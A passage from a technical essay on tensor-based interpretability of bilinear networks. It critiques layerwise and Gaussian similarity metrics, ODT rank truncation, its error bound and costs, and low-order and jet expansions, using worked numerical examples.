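Two 1s and two 2s can be arranged in six ways. The tensor of $\mathcal{A}$ is nonzero only at 1122 and 2211, and the tensor of $\mathcal{B}$ only at the other four, 1212, 1221, 2112 and 2121. The recursion therefore gives squared norms of $\tfrac12$ for $\mathcal{A}$ and $\tfrac14$ for $\mathcal{B}$, although the functions are equal. Full symmetrisation would put $\tfrac16$ in all six places for both networks, giving each a squared norm of $\tfrac16$.

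Two networks that compute the same function can even have a negative similarity. Suppose a third network computes $-1$ times the first version of $x_1^2x_2^2$ plus 2 times the second. Its output is again $x_1^2x_2^2$, but its layerwise similarity to $\mathcal{A}$ is $-1/\sqrt3 \approx -0.58$.

Something similar can happen in ordinary residual networks, with the constant 1 taking the place of $x_2$. One network adds $x_1^2$ to the residual stream in its first layer and leaves the stream unchanged in its second. Another leaves the stream unchanged in its first layer and adds $x_1^2$ in its second. Both compute $x_1 + x_1^2$. The recursion gives an inner product of $\tfrac14$ and squared norms of $\tfrac34$ and $\tfrac12$, so the similarity is about 0.41, all of it from the term $x_1$, which both networks carry in the same way.

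This conflicts with part of what Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues claim. The guarantee described in the previous section holds for fully symmetrised tensors. They also require that moving a mechanism from one layer to another leave the score unchanged, and they argue in their appendix that layerwise symmetrisation still gives a one-to-one match between tensors and polynomials. The match holds for one layer, but these examples show that it fails for two.

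A layerwise similarity of 1 still proves that the functions match up to scale, but a lower score doesn't prove that they differ. The three inner products also give the squared distance between the tree tensors, $\langle A,A\rangle - 2\langle A,B\rangle + \langle B,B\rangle$. Full symmetrisation is a projection, so it can shorten this distance but not lengthen it. A small layerwise distance therefore proves that the fully symmetrised tensors are close, but a large one doesn't prove that they are far apart, since the layerwise distance is $\sqrt{3}/2$ in the residual example, where the true distance is 0. For checking whether two deep networks are equal, the test with random inputs from the previous section takes less computation and is more reliable.

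The paper's experiments use one-layer networks and are unaffected, except for the one on a two-layer language model. If that model's layerwise similarity drops between two checkpoints, its overall function may have changed, or a computation may only have moved from one layer to the other.

### The Gaussian metric

Another solution is to define the inner product through the networks' outputs. If the entries of $x$ are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, define

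$$\langle \mathcal{A},\mathcal{B}\rangle_{\text{Gauss}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{A}(x)\cdot\mathcal{B}(x)\big].$$

This similarity depends only on the two functions, so equal functions always have similarity 1, whatever their trees look like. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues show how to compute it from the weights without sampling inputs. They use Isserlis' theorem, by which the expected value of a product of standard normal variables is a sum over all ways of dividing the factors into pairs. A pairing contributes 1 if each pair consists of two copies of the same variable, and 0 otherwise. For example, $\mathbb{E}[x_1^4] = 3$, because four factors can be paired in three ways.

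A product of two outputs of degree $n$ has $2n$ factors, $n$ from each network. Some pairs join a factor of $\mathcal{A}$ to a factor of $\mathcal{B}$, and others join two factors of the same network. Grouping the pairings by the number $m$ of pairs inside $\mathcal{A}$ gives

$$\langle \mathcal{A},\mathcal{B}\rangle_{\text{Gauss}} = \sum_{m=0}^{\lfloor n/2\rfloor} c_{n,m}\,\langle\tau^mA,\,\tau^mB\rangle,\qquad c_{n,m} = \binom{n}{2m}^{2}\big((2m-1)!!\big)^2\,(n-2m)!$$

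Here $A$ and $B$ are the fully symmetrised tensors. The operator $\tau$ takes a partial trace by setting two input indices equal and summing over them. The double factorial $(2m-1)!!$ is the product of the odd numbers up to $2m-1$, and equals the number of ways to split $2m$ objects into pairs.

For one bilinear layer with a single output, the formula reduces to

$$2\langle S_A,S_B\rangle + \mathrm{tr}(S_A)\,\mathrm{tr}(S_B).$$

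Each trace is that network's average output. The running example $y$ has $\|S\|^2 = 25.5$ and trace 1, so $\mathbb{E}[y^2] = 2\times25.5 + 1 = 52$. Expanding the square also gives $9\cdot3 + 25 + 4\cdot3 - 12 = 52$. The trace needs only one dot product per hidden unit, so for a single layer the Gaussian metric takes hardly more computation than the ordinary inner product.

Biases complicate the formula because it assumes that every input is normally distributed, and the constant in a lifted input isn't. The function $1\cdot1$ has an expected square of 1, but treating the constant as a normal variable gives 3. An exact calculation has to separate terms by how often the constant appears. The Gaussian metric and full symmetrisation give a similarity of 1 to exactly the same pairs of networks and differ only in how they score other pairs, although the paper calls the Gaussian metric a finer equivalence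 relation.

### Does the Gaussian metric work for deep networks?

The recursion relies on each branch of the tree having its own partner in the other network. Gaussian pairings don't respect this. For two bilinear layers, the eight factors can be paired in 105 ways:

| Pairings for two bilinear layers | Number |
|---|---|
| Between the networks, preserving the tree | 8 |
| Between the networks, mixing branches | 16 |
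| One pair inside each network | 72 |
| Two pairs inside each network | 9 |

The published version of the recursion omits the factor $\tfrac12$ and adds up exactly the first eight. For the square of the running example, these sum to $8\times650.25 = 5{,}202$, while the exact value of $\mathbb{E}[y^4]$ is 26,124. For the two versions of $x_1^2x_2^2$, all three Gaussian inner products should be 9, but the recursion gives 4 and 2 for the squared norms and 0 for the inner product between the two versions.

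In the published version, $D_A(E_\parallel+E_\times)D_B^\top$ is exactly the covariance between the two networks' outputs if the inputs to a bilinear layer are jointly normal with mean zero. Applying this formula layer by layer treats every hidden vector as normal with mean zero. Products of normal variables aren't normal and often have a nonzero mean, so from the second layer on the formula only approximates the covariance.

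Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues say that the recursion works only if the metric preserves the tree. Their appendix gives the layerwise recursion for deep networks and the pairing formula for the Gaussian metric, but no algorithm that combines them. Adding up the pairings directly is infeasible for their two-layer attention model. The model has degree 25, so the formula has to pair 50 factors, which can be done in about $5.8\times10^{31}$ ways. In *If you're interpreting less than 1B parameter models*, Riggs mentions efficient algorithms that avoid writing out a ninth-order tensor, but doesn't specify them. A ninth-order tensor would fit three bilinear layers, with eight input indices and one output index, whereas the attention model's tensor has 26 indices.

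The tensor similarity scores in the language-model experiment probably come from the layerwise recursion, so they lack the Gaussian metric's guarantee. The experiment also compares logits on random Gaussian inputs. If the tensor scores used the exact Gaussian metric, the two comparisons should look much alike, apart from differences due to sampling noise and input scale. But the paper reports that tensor similarity shows clear blocks of similar checkpoints, while "existing metrics", which seem to include the Gaussian comparison, blur together all but the earliest checkpoints.

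Sampling works at any depth, since one can run both networks on random inputs and average the products of their outputs. But at high degree, a few extreme inputs can dominate the average. Estimating the squared norm of $x_1^4$ to within 10% (one standard error) takes about 18,000 samples, while $x_1^{25}$ takes about $8\times10^{16}$. A high power of a single input is an extreme case, but it shows that sampling isn't always practical.

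### Attention across positions

With attention, the input is a whole text, so every hidden coordinate has a position as well as a feature. For $T$ positions and width $d$, a naive Gram matrix has $(Td)^2$ entries. The small language model has 512 positions and width 256, so the matrix would have $1.7\times10^{10}$ entries and take up 69 gigabytes in single precision. The Khatri-Rao identity in *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant* avoids the table of position pairs in a forward pass, but it doesn't shrink the Gram matrix, which compares the tensors for those positions.

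Without biases, most of the matrix $G$ is zero. In one attention layer, each term in the output at position $i$ has two factors from $i$ and three from some position $j \le i$. Suppose $G$ has nonzero entries only between equal positions, as the identity does. Two terms can overlap only if they use the same positions the same number of times. Since the output position supplies two factors and the other position three, overlapping terms must have the same output position, so the next $G$ has the same pattern. The residual term has one factor from $i$ and four constants, so it doesn't change the pattern.

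This leaves 512 blocks of 256×256, about 34 million entries, or 134 megabytes. Each layer still needs a sum over the 131,328 pairs of positions with $j \le i$. When $i \ne j$, only 12 of the 120 permutations of the five factors match the positions correctly, and each reduces to products of small matrices. The calculation needs much more computation than for a bilinear MLP, but it should be feasible.

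The biases on the small model's queries and keys fill in the missing blocks, because they produce terms that contain only $x_j$ and constants. The same term can then appear in the outputs at two different positions, which makes the entries between those positions nonzero. The exact recursion would need the full 69-gigabyte matrix.

The paper doesn't explain how its calculation handles positions. Its general formula for these models uses copies of a single $d$-dimensional input vector. If that formula is applied literally to attention, all five factors come from the same token, so the calculation compares the networks only on one-token texts. The Gram matrix then has just 65,536 entries, apart from the constant. But swapping a head's queries and keys changes nothing on such a text, because $(Qx)\cdot(Kx) = (Kx)\cdot(Qx)$. Rotary position embeddings have no effect either, since the distance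 is always 0. Both can change the output on longer texts, so two networks could get a similarity of 1 from this version and still behave differently.

A short context avoids this problem with little loss. With eight positions, the complete Gram matrix has about 4.2 million entries, and the recursion can include every bias. Each term of a two-layer attention network involves at most seven positions, so eight are enough for every pattern of shared and distinct tokens to occur, although only at distances of up to seven.

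## Compressing the connections between layers

The Gram recursion works with the network at its full size. Rank truncation makes the network smaller by removing directions from the vectors that one layer passes to the next. Choosing which directions to remove requires considering the whole network, because one layer's weights alone don't determine how much each direction matters.

### Gauge freedom

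The Gram recursion gives the same result whatever hidden coordinates a network uses, because the full tensor doesn't change when an invertible matrix $U$ multiplies one layer's output and the next layer undoes it with $U^{-1}$. This freedom to choose coordinates on a bond is called gauge freedom, a term from physics.

As an example, let the first layer compute $a = x_1^2$ and $b = 10x_2^2$, and let the second compute

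$$y = 3a^2 + 0.01b^2 = 3x_1^4 + x_2^4.$$

The usual way to rank directions is the singular value decomposition (SVD), which splits a matrix into perpendicular directions and gives each one a size, its singular value. In the first layer, $b$ has the singular value 10 and $a$ has 1. In the second, $a$ has 3 and $b$ has 0.01. The two rankings contradict each other, and both depend on an arbitrary choice of units. Rescaling $b$ so that $b = x_2^2$ and $y = 3a^2 + b^2$ changes the singular values without changing the function.

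*Beyond Components* (2025) applies SVD locally in this way to ordinary transformers, decomposing attention and MLP matrices separately after folding in the biases through a constant input. In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) object to local methods in general because simplifying each component in isolation rules out finding any structure that spans several of them.

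Gauge freedom doesn't extend to the hidden units inside a bilinear layer, where the elementwise product allows only reordering and rescaling. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues add that a residual stream fixes the coordinates, because it carries the input's coordinates through every layer. Treating the residual connection as part of each layer's tensor gives every bond its own $U$ again, but the connection then becomes a general matrix instead of a plain copy.

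### The three steps of ODT

Dooms and colleagues use gauge freedom to put a stack of bilinear layers into coordinates in which every direction is ranked by its effect on the whole network. Their algorithm is called ODT, short for orthogonalisation, diagonalisation and truncation. It starts from symmetrised layers, so swapping the two inputs to a layer's third-order tensor, called its core, doesn't change the result.

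**Orthogonalisation** runs from input to output. We write the first core as a matrix with one row per output and one column per pair of inputs, then factor this matrix as $CQ$, where $C$ is a small square matrix and the rows of $Q$ are perpendicular and have length 1. We keep $Q$ as the new core, multiply $C$ into both inputs of the next core, and repeat. The last $C$ goes into the unembedding. Orthogonalisation leaves the full tensor unchanged. Afterwards, the coordinates on every bond correspond to perpendicular tensors of norm 1 over the network's inputs, so the sizes of the coordinates no longer depend on arbitrary units.

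**Diagonalisation** runs from output to input. For each bond it computes a Gram matrix $G$ that measures how much of the full tensor's squared norm passes through each direction. At the top, $G = W^\top W$, where $W$ is the new unembedding. Below a core $f$ with output index $k$ and input indices $j$ and $m$, the next matrix is

$$G'_{jj'} = \sum_{k,k',m} f_{kjm}\,G_{kk'}\,f_{k'j'm}.$$

The other input, $m$, needs no weights of its own because orthogonalisation has turned the inner products beneath it into an identity matrix. The eigenvectors of $G$ become the new coordinates of the bond. Each eigenvalue is its direction's contribution to the squared norm of the full tensor, so the eigenvalues on every bond add up to that squared norm. Changing to these coordinates is another gauge choice, so it also leaves the function unchanged.

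**Truncation** removes the directions with the smallest eigenvalues. Only this step changes the function, except where an eigenvalue is exactly zero.

In the example, the first layer factors with $C = \mathrm{diag}(1, 10)$. Multiplying $C$ into both inputs of the second layer changes its matrix from $\mathrm{diag}(3, 0.01)$ to $\mathrm{diag}(3, 1)$. The Gram matrix of the bond between the layers is then $\mathrm{diag}(9, 1)$, so $a$ accounts for nine tenths of the squared norm. Dropping $b$ leaves $3x_1^4$, with a relative error of $\sqrt{1/10}$, or 32%. The result does not depend on the units chosen for $a$ and $b$.

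The example shows that truncation doesn't always leave the network's cores orthonormal, although Dooms and colleagues write that it does. Scaled to length 1, the second core is $\mathrm{diag}(3,1)/\sqrt{10}$. After the cut, its one remaining entry is $3/\sqrt{10} \approx 0.95$, so its length is no longer 1. Anyone who wants to measure or truncate the smaller network again should orthogonalise it first.

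### Why one decomposition serves every copy

An unrolled three-layer network has 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 15 bonds. A general tree would need a separate decomposition for each bond, but ODT needs only four, one per level.

Copies at the same level share weights, so the subtrees below them are identical. Their surroundings are also identical, because exchanging the two inputs of a symmetrised core leaves the full tensor unchanged, and a series of such exchanges can move any copy to the position of any other at its level. All copies at one level therefore have the same $G$, and the same projection is right for all of them. The truncated network can still share weights between copies, so it runs as an ordinary stack of layers.

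### The error bound

The bound for ODT follows the proof for hierarchical SVD, an older method for trees of tensors that don't share weights. A tree with $L$ layers has $2^{L+1}-1$ bonds. To keep the relative error of the full tensor below $\varepsilon$, each bond may lose at most a fraction

$$\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2^{L+1}-1}$$

of the squared norm. The divisor is 15 for three layers and 8,191 for twelve. If the total error is to stay within 10%, a bond can lose 0.067% of the squared norm in the three-layer network and 0.00012% in the twelve-layer one.

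The condition that Dooms and colleagues print measures this loss incorrectly. It uses $\|G\|_F^2$, the sum of the squared eigenvalues of $G$, but those eigenvalues are already squared singular values. *Incremental Hierarchical Tucker Decomposition* (2024) states the underlying theorem, which it credits to Grasedyck (2010): the total squared error is at most the sum of the squared norms of the parts removed at each node. The condition should therefore use the trace, the plain sum of the eigenvalues:

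$$\mathrm{tr}\,G_i - \mathrm{tr}\,G_i' \;\le\; \frac{\varepsilon^2}{2^{L+1}-1}\,\mathrm{tr}\,G_i .$$

The difference matters when many small directions add up. Consider the one-layer network

$$y = x_0^2 + 0.1\,(x_1^2 + \dots + x_{100}^2).$$

On its input bond, $G$ has one eigenvalue of 1 and a hundred of 0.01. Removing the hundred small directions discards half of the squared norm, a relative error of 71%. Under the printed condition, the loss is computed as 0.01 out of 1.01 and the error bound is 17%. The formula would be right if $G$ held the singular values themselves, so this may only be a notation error, but implementations should use the trace.

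According to *Tensor completion in hierarchical tensor representations* (2014), the error of hierarchical SVD on a tensor with $d$ indices and a balanced tree is at most $\sqrt{2d-3}$ times that of the best approximation of the same rank. An $L$-layer network has $2^L$ input indices and one output index, so this factor is $\sqrt{2^{L+1}-1}$, about 3.9 for three layers and 90 for twelve. *An Efficient Randomized Hierarchical Tucker Decomposition* (2026) derives a bound for truncating one level at a time, but its factor also grows with the square root of the number of projections on each level.

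Some deep networks lose almost as much as the bound allows. Let the first layer compute $x_1^2 + 0.03x_2^2$ and let each later layer square the result. On the lowest bond, $x_2$ accounts for only 0.09% of the squared norm at any depth. Removing $x_2$ from a three-layer network discards 0.36% of the full tensor's squared norm. Removing it from a twelve-layer network discards 84%, because the full tensor contains 2,048 copies of the first layer and each copy loses 0.09%. At $x_1 = x_2 = 1$, the truncated twelve-layer network outputs 1, while the original outputs about $10^{26}$.

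The bound applies before truncation and covers the worst case. After truncation, the Gram recursion can compute the exact distance between the old and new tree tensors, so the bound is unnecessary for a particular network.

Even an exact distance between tensors isn't a limit on the task loss, which Dooms and colleagues leave to future work. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, an error $\Delta$ in the full tensor changes the output vector for a lifted input $\tilde x$ by at most

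$$\|\Delta\|\,\|\tilde x\|^{2^L}.$$

An image with 1,000 pixels of brightness 0.5 has a lifted input of length 15.8. With three layers, the inequality uses the eighth power of this length, about four billion. Real errors will usually be far below the resulting bound, but this can't be established from the tensor norm alone. The norm also weights every input direction equally, so compression based on it can keep a direction that never varies in the data and discard one that determines the output for many examples.

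### The experiment on house numbers

The only published test of ODT uses the three-layer house-number classifier described earlier, which has width 256 and a test accuracy of about 85% on greyscale photographs from the SVHN dataset. ODT removed about 70% of the bond dimensions without lowering the accuracy, and removing about 90% lowered it slightly.

To compare ODT with a separate SVD of each layer, Dooms and colleagues used an effective dimension, which is low when a few directions account for most of the total:

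| Bond | Local SVD | ODT |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding to layer 1 | 83.4 | 2.1 |
| Layer 1 to layer 2 | 165.9 | 3.3 |
| Layer 2 to layer 3 | 100.5 | 13.3 |
| Layer 3 to unembedding | 229.2 | 5.7 |

The local spectra have long tails, so no layer looks low-rank on its own. The low-rank structure appears only when ODT accounts for the later layers. The paper compares effective dimensions but doesn't report the accuracy after an equally large cut by local SVD.

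Not all of the reduction in the last row comes from training. The unembedding has only ten outputs, one per digit, so they depend on at most ten directions of the 256-dimensional vector. Even an untrained network could lose the other 246 without any change in its output. If the 70% counts all four bonds equally, those 246 directions account for about 24 of the 70 percentage points.

The constant input also lowers the ODT figures. An effective dimension below 2 would mean that a layer uses only products with the constant and is therefore linear. The first two layers come close to this. Without the constant, Dooms and colleagues report an effective dimension of about 14 for all layers, which they interpret as the intrinsic dimension of the dataset. A value of 14 can't be right for the last bond, whose rank is at most 10, but it is still far below the local SVD figures for the other bonds.

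They also compared χ-nets with ReLU networks at each depth:

| Layers | χ-net | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.8% | 85.7% |
| 2 | 84.2% | 86.4% |
| 3 | 85.4% | 87.3% |
| 4 | 86.5% | 88.0% |

A linear model reaches only 23%, so the task requires some multiplication. But a single bilinear layer gets 83.8%, and the next two add only 1.6 points. The early layers of the three-layer network may be simple because this task hardly requires them. A task that depends on several rounds of multiplication would be a harder test of whether trained bonds have low rank. More training could widen the gap to ReLU, since the ReLU networks benefited from extra epochs and the χ-nets sometimes didn't.

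The new coordinates can be interpreted in this network. The rows of the transformed embedding look like edge detectors or rough digits, and the constant ends up in its own coordinate, although the algorithm doesn't force this. The recognisable digits mentioned earlier are the last layer's leading positive eigenvectors, one per digit, traced back to the pixels. The next eigenvector often shows the digit's most prominent stroke. Negative eigenvectors tend to show strokes that would turn the digit into another. For a 5, one such stroke closes the top, which would make it look like a 9.

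The same features can explain a single prediction. One image of a 3 looked almost like a 9, and a feature for 9 made the largest positive contribution. Many smaller negative contributions lowered the score for 9, so 3 scored slightly higher. Truncating to the largest contributions could reverse such a decision, even if it barely changed the average accuracy.

The loss changed less simply than the accuracy, dipping after the researchers had removed about 90% of the dimensions and then rising sharply as they removed more. They are uncertain about the cause, but they hypothesise that the network has a core that generalises and a long tail of spurious correlations. Removing part of the tail might then upset a balance, while removing all of it would help.

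Smaller logits could also explain why the loss dips while accuracy falls slightly. The loss penalises confident mistakes heavily, so shrinking all the logits of an overconfident classifier can lower its loss without correcting any prediction. One test would be to multiply the logits by the best single constant at each level of truncation. If the dip disappeared, confidence would be enough to explain it.

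### Cost, and how to avoid the dense core

For each layer of width $h$, ODT takes on the order of $h^4$ steps and $h^3$ memory because it factors and multiplies dense cores of size $h \times h^2$. At width 256, $h^4$ is about 4.3 billion and one core takes up 67 megabytes at four bytes per entry. At width 4,096, $h^4$ is $2.8\times10^{14}$ and one core takes up about 275 gigabytes. Dooms and colleagues note that memory runs out first.

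The dense core isn't necessary, however. Every change of coordinates in ODT multiplies a core by small matrices on its three sides, so the layer can stay in the form $D$, $L$, $R$. For orthogonalisation, running the Gram recursion on the network and itself gives a matrix $M$ for each layer, and any $C$ with $CC^\top = M$ will do. For diagonalisation, let $N = D^\top GD$. Substituting the symmetrised bilinear layer into the formula for $G'$ gives

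$$G' = \tfrac14\big[L^\top(N\odot RR^\top)L + L^\top(N\odot RL^\top)R + R^\top(N\odot LR^\top)L + R^\top(N\odot LL^\top)R\big],$$

where $D$, $L$ and $R$ are the weights after orthogonalisation. For the second layer of the example, $D = (3, 1)$ and $L = R = I$, and the formula again gives $\mathrm{diag}(9,1)$.

With width 4,096 and 16,384 hidden units, this derivation reduces the work to about $1.7\times10^{13}$ multiplications per layer. The largest arrays are about 1.1 gigabytes each, so a single large GPU could hold them. The method loses some numerical precision because computing $M$ squares the singular values. In double precision, directions with singular values below about $10^{-8}$ of the largest are lost to rounding error, but truncation would normally remove those anyway.

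The factored form also takes less storage after truncation. A χ-net layer of width 256 has two weight matrices with about 131,000 numbers between them, ignoring biases. Cutting each bond to 77 dimensions, 30% of the original, leaves a dense core with 456,533 entries, more than the original layer had. Storing the truncated layer as three 77×256 matrices takes only 59,136 numbers.

### What attention would change

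No one seems to have published an extension of ODT to transformers. In *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, Riggs describes ODT as a method for stacks of bilinear layers. Tarasov and colleagues, surveying tensor methods for language models in August 2026, count only three substantive works on interpretability. The closest work, by Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues, compares checkpoints of a two-layer attention model but doesn't truncate the model's bonds. Gauderis and colleagues, who include the ODT paper's two lead authors, still describe the tensor-network results as early and list automated simplification of models as future work.

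Bilinear attention would be the first component to need the factored form, because its dense core, with five inputs and one output, has $h^6$ entries, or $2.8\times10^{14}$ at width 256. The query, key, value and output matrices remain small.

The copies of a bond would no longer be interchangeable either. Two of the five inputs come from the position that receives information and three from the position that supplies it. The two roles generally have different Gram matrices, say $G_{\text{to}}$ and $G_{\text{from}}$, but the layer below uses the same weights for both. One compromise is to diagonalise $2G_{\text{to}} + 3G_{\text{from}}$, which minimises the total squared norm removed across the five copies, weighted equally. Another is to give each role its own projection, which keeps more of the tensor for the same rank but makes the model harder to interpret.

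Positions cause a more serious problem for orthogonalisation. With a causal mask, the output at position 500 sums over more tokens than the output at position 5, so its coordinates have different norms and inner products. A single matrix $C$ can't make the coordinates orthonormal at both positions, but a transformer uses the same weights at every position. Using a separate matrix for each position would preserve the algorithm but break this weight sharing. Averaging over positions would keep the sharing, but the eigenvalues would no longer measure exactly what truncation removes, and the error bound wouldn't apply as stated.

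Depth also matters more, because a block with bilinear attention and a bilinear MLP has ten branches, so twelve blocks unroll into a tree with more than a trillion bonds. Even if the error bound could be adapted, it would permit a loss of only about a trillionth of $\varepsilon^2$ per bond, too small to justify any useful cut in advance.

It's also unclear whether the bonds of a language model have low rank. The digit classifier has ten outputs and no residual stream. The small language model of Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues has 4,096 output tokens and a width of 256, so its unembedding can use every direction of the final vector, and the residual stream carries every direction from the earlier bonds directly to the unembedding. The architecture therefore doesn't guarantee that any direction can be removed without changing the output, as it did for 246 directions in the classifier, so truncation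 would depend on training having made some of the eigenvalues small.

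## Keeping only low-order interactions

Unlike rank truncation, order truncation keeps every direction of every bond and removes products with too many factors. To truncate by degree, we sort the terms of the network's polynomial into parts,

$$f(x) = f_0 + f_1(x) + f_2(x) + \dots + f_n(x),$$

where $f_m$ contains all terms of degree $m$, and drop every part above a chosen degree $k$. Stopping at $k = 1$ leaves a linear function. Stopping at $k = 2$ leaves one matrix per output for the lifted input, which an analyst can study through its eigenvectors as if the network had only one bilinear layer.

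### The number of low-degree terms

In a stack of $L$ residual bilinear layers without biases, the input is the only degree-1 term. In a degree-2 term, $x$ passes through one layer, so there are $L$ of them. In a degree-3 term, one bracket of a layer contains the output of an earlier layer, and the other contains $x$. With $L(L-1)/2$ pairs of layers and two choices of bracket, there are $L(L-1)$ such terms. By the earlier rule $p(t) \to p(t) + p(t)^2$, the number of degree-$k$ terms grows like $L^{k-1}$. A twelve-layer stack has 1, 12, 132 and 1,386 terms of degrees 1 to 4, out of about $10^{834}$ in total.

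All terms of the same degree add up to a single tensor, whose size depends on the width $d$ but not on depth. A degree-$k$ tensor has about $d^k$ coefficients per output. With 256 inputs, degree 3 alone has 2.8 million distinct coefficients per output after symmetrisation.

Truncating by interaction order in tokens suits attention better than truncating by degree. A limit of two tokens keeps everything that a single attention layer computes, but any cut below degree 5 removes attention from the model, because bilinear attention without biases multiplies five factors.

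One-hot inputs are another reason to count tokens instead of factors. On such inputs the running example reduces to the linear function $3x_1 - 2x_2$, but keeping only terms of degree at most 1 would remove every term of the original polynomial, because they all have degree 2.

### A forward pass on power series

An analyst can find out how much each degree contributes on a given input without computing any coefficients. If we multiply the input by a number $a$, every term of degree $m$ gains a factor $a^m$, so

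$$f(ax) = \sum_m a^m f_m(x).$$

The value of $f_m(x)$ is therefore the coefficient of $a^m$ in the output. To compute it, we replace each hidden vector with a truncated power series in $a$, stored as a short list of vectors $h_0, h_1, \dots, h_k$. At the input, $h_1 = x$ and the others are zero. Weight matrices multiply each vector in the list separately, and biases are added only to $h_0$. A bilinear layer multiplies two series:

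$$h'_m = D\sum_{i+j=m} (Lh_i)\odot(Rh_j), \qquad m \le k.$$

Each layer discards all powers above $a^k$. The parts we keep are still exact, because multiplication never lowers a power of $a$. Attention works the same way, with five series in each product. For a stack of bilinear layers, the matrix multiplications take about as long as $k+1$ ordinary forward passes, regardless of the network's degree. One more ordinary pass gives $f(x)$, and subtracting the kept parts from it gives the exact truncation error on that input.

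For example, take two scalar layers that each compute $y = x + 0.1x^2$. The first turns $ax$ into $ax + 0.1a^2x^2$, and the second turns that into

$$ax + 0.2a^2x^2 + 0.02a^3x^3 + 0.001a^4x^4.$$

Software can automate these steps with Taylor-mode automatic differentiation, an experimental feature of the JAX library, according to *Jet Expansions of Residual Computation* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024).

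Random masking can instead split the output by the number of tokens involved. Suppose we keep each token's vector independently with probability $p$ and otherwise replace it with zeros. A term that involves $m$ different tokens survives with probability $p^m$, so the average output is $\sum_m p^m g_m(x)$, where $g_m$ is the sum of all terms that involve $m$ tokens. Averages at several values of $p$ determine each $g_m$, although small sampling errors lead to large errors in $g_m$ when $m$ is large. For $m \le 2$, we can compute $g_m$ exactly by running the model on every input that keeps at most two tokens, which takes 131,329 passes for a text of 512 tokens.

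### When dropping terms fails

At $x = 1$, the degree-1 through degree-4 parts of the two-layer example are 1, 0.2, 0.02 and 0.001, and dropping everything above degree 2 loses 1.7% of the output. At $x = 10$, the parts are 10, 20, 20 and 10, and the same truncation loses half of the output. Making the input ten times larger multiplies the degree-$m$ part of the output by $10^m$, so the highest-degree nonzero part dominates for large enough inputs.

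Depth can cause the same failure even when the input is small. Twelve of these layers turn $x = 1$ into about 19.7, but the parts of degree 1 and 2 are only 1 and 1.2, so the truncated network outputs 11% of the correct value. The 132 terms of degree 3 contribute 0.01 each, or 1.32 in total, and the 1,386 terms of degree 4 add another 1.386. This example is unusually bad, because terms with opposite signs may partly cancel in a trained network. The house-number classifier of Dooms and colleagues is a more promising case for truncation, since its first two layers are nearly linear.

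The result also depends on where $x = 0$ lies. If we expand the two-layer example around $x = 10$ instead, we get

$$f(10+u) = 60 + 15u + 1.4u^2 + \dots$$

At $x = 11$, the correct value is 76.46. These three terms give 76.4, while the quadratic expansion around zero gives 35.2. A low-order description can therefore be accurate near its centre and badly wrong elsewhere.

### Jet expansions of ordinary transformers

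Chen and colleagues expand ordinary transformers around centres other than zero. Their building block is the jet, a truncated Taylor series treated as a function of both its centre and the point where it is evaluated. One reason to move the centre is that the Taylor series of RMSNorm around zero converges only for vectors whose mean square is below the tiny constant $\epsilon$, which rules out realistic activations.

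In a residual network with two blocks, the second block receives the sum of the embedding and the first block's output. Its nonlinearity mixes the two, so its output doesn't split into a separate term for each. Chen and colleagues take a jet centred on each of the two summands and average the jets, using weights that sum to 1. Doing this at every block of an $L$-block network produces $2^L$ paths from input to output, plus a remainder equal to the difference between the original network's output and the sum of the paths.

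Suppose the second block computes $0.1u^2$ and receives $u = 10 + 10$, so the correct output is 40. Averaging the jets centred on each 10 gives 10 at order zero, 30 at order one and 40 at order two. In a polynomial network, a jet is exact once its order reaches the layer's degree. For general networks, Chen and colleagues warn that the remainder may not vanish, even at high orders. They describe the method as a way to rewrite a network rather than approximate it. On 100 sentences, the expanded logits of several GPT models had a cosine similarity close to 1 with the originals, but cosine similarity ignores errors in the overall size of the logits.

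Chen and colleagues' simplest paths skip attention and produce bigrams, which are scores for each possible next token given only the current one. They computed these from the weights of Llama-2-7B before and after its fine-tuning for chat. The probability of toxic bigrams barely changed, from 0.03445 to 0.03377, while the model's score on the ToxiGen toxicity benchmark fell from 21.25 to 0. They conclude that fine-tuning hid the toxic knowledge without removing it. Their prompting tests support this, since the most explicit prompts still drew toxic text from the chat model 84% of the time, compared with 88% for the original.

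But a bigram path can only represent the effect of one token. If fine-tuning changed how the model responds to its context, that change is in terms involving several tokens, which the bigrams leave out. So the comparison is also an example of a low-order summary missing a large change in behaviour. The study stops at bigrams and trigrams. Even with a small vocabulary of 4,096 tokens, a table of all pairs has 17 million entries, and one of all triples has 69 billion.

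### Hermite polynomials and the best low-degree fit

Dropping the high-degree terms usually doesn't give the best low-degree approximation. Suppose $f(x) = x^3$ and $x$ has a standard normal distribution. Dropping the degree-3 term leaves 0, with a mean squared error of $\mathbb{E}[x^6] = 15$. The best linear fit is $3x$, because its slope is

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[x^3\cdot x]}{\mathbb{E}[x^2]} = \frac{3}{1} = 3.$$

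This fit has an error of 6, so a linear function accounts for 60% of the variance of $x^3$.

Hermite polynomials make such fits easy to find. The first few are

$$\mathrm{He}_0 = 1,\quad \mathrm{He}_1 = x,\quad \mathrm{He}_2 = x^2 - 1,\quad \mathrm{He}_3 = x^3 - 3x.$$

Hermite polynomials are orthogonal under the standard normal distribution, meaning that the product of any two different ones averages to zero. If we write a function as a sum of Hermite polynomials, dropping those above degree $k$ leaves the best approximation of degree $k$. For example, $x^3 = \mathrm{He}_3 + 3\,\mathrm{He}_1$, and dropping $\mathrm{He}_3$ leaves $3x$. For several independent inputs, products of Hermite polynomials in each variable work the same way.

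The difference can be large. Give the two-layer example normally distributed inputs with a standard deviation of 10, so that $x = 10z$ with $z$ standard normal. Then

$$f = 10z + 20z^2 + 20z^3 + 10z^4 = 50 + 70\,\mathrm{He}_1 + 80\,\mathrm{He}_2 + 20\,\mathrm{He}_3 + 10\,\mathrm{He}_4,$$

where the Hermite polynomials are in $z$. Dropping $z^3$ and $z^4$ gives a mean squared error equal to 73% of the function's variance. Dropping $\mathrm{He}_3$ and $\mathrm{He}_4$ reduces this to 21%, although both approximations are quadratic.

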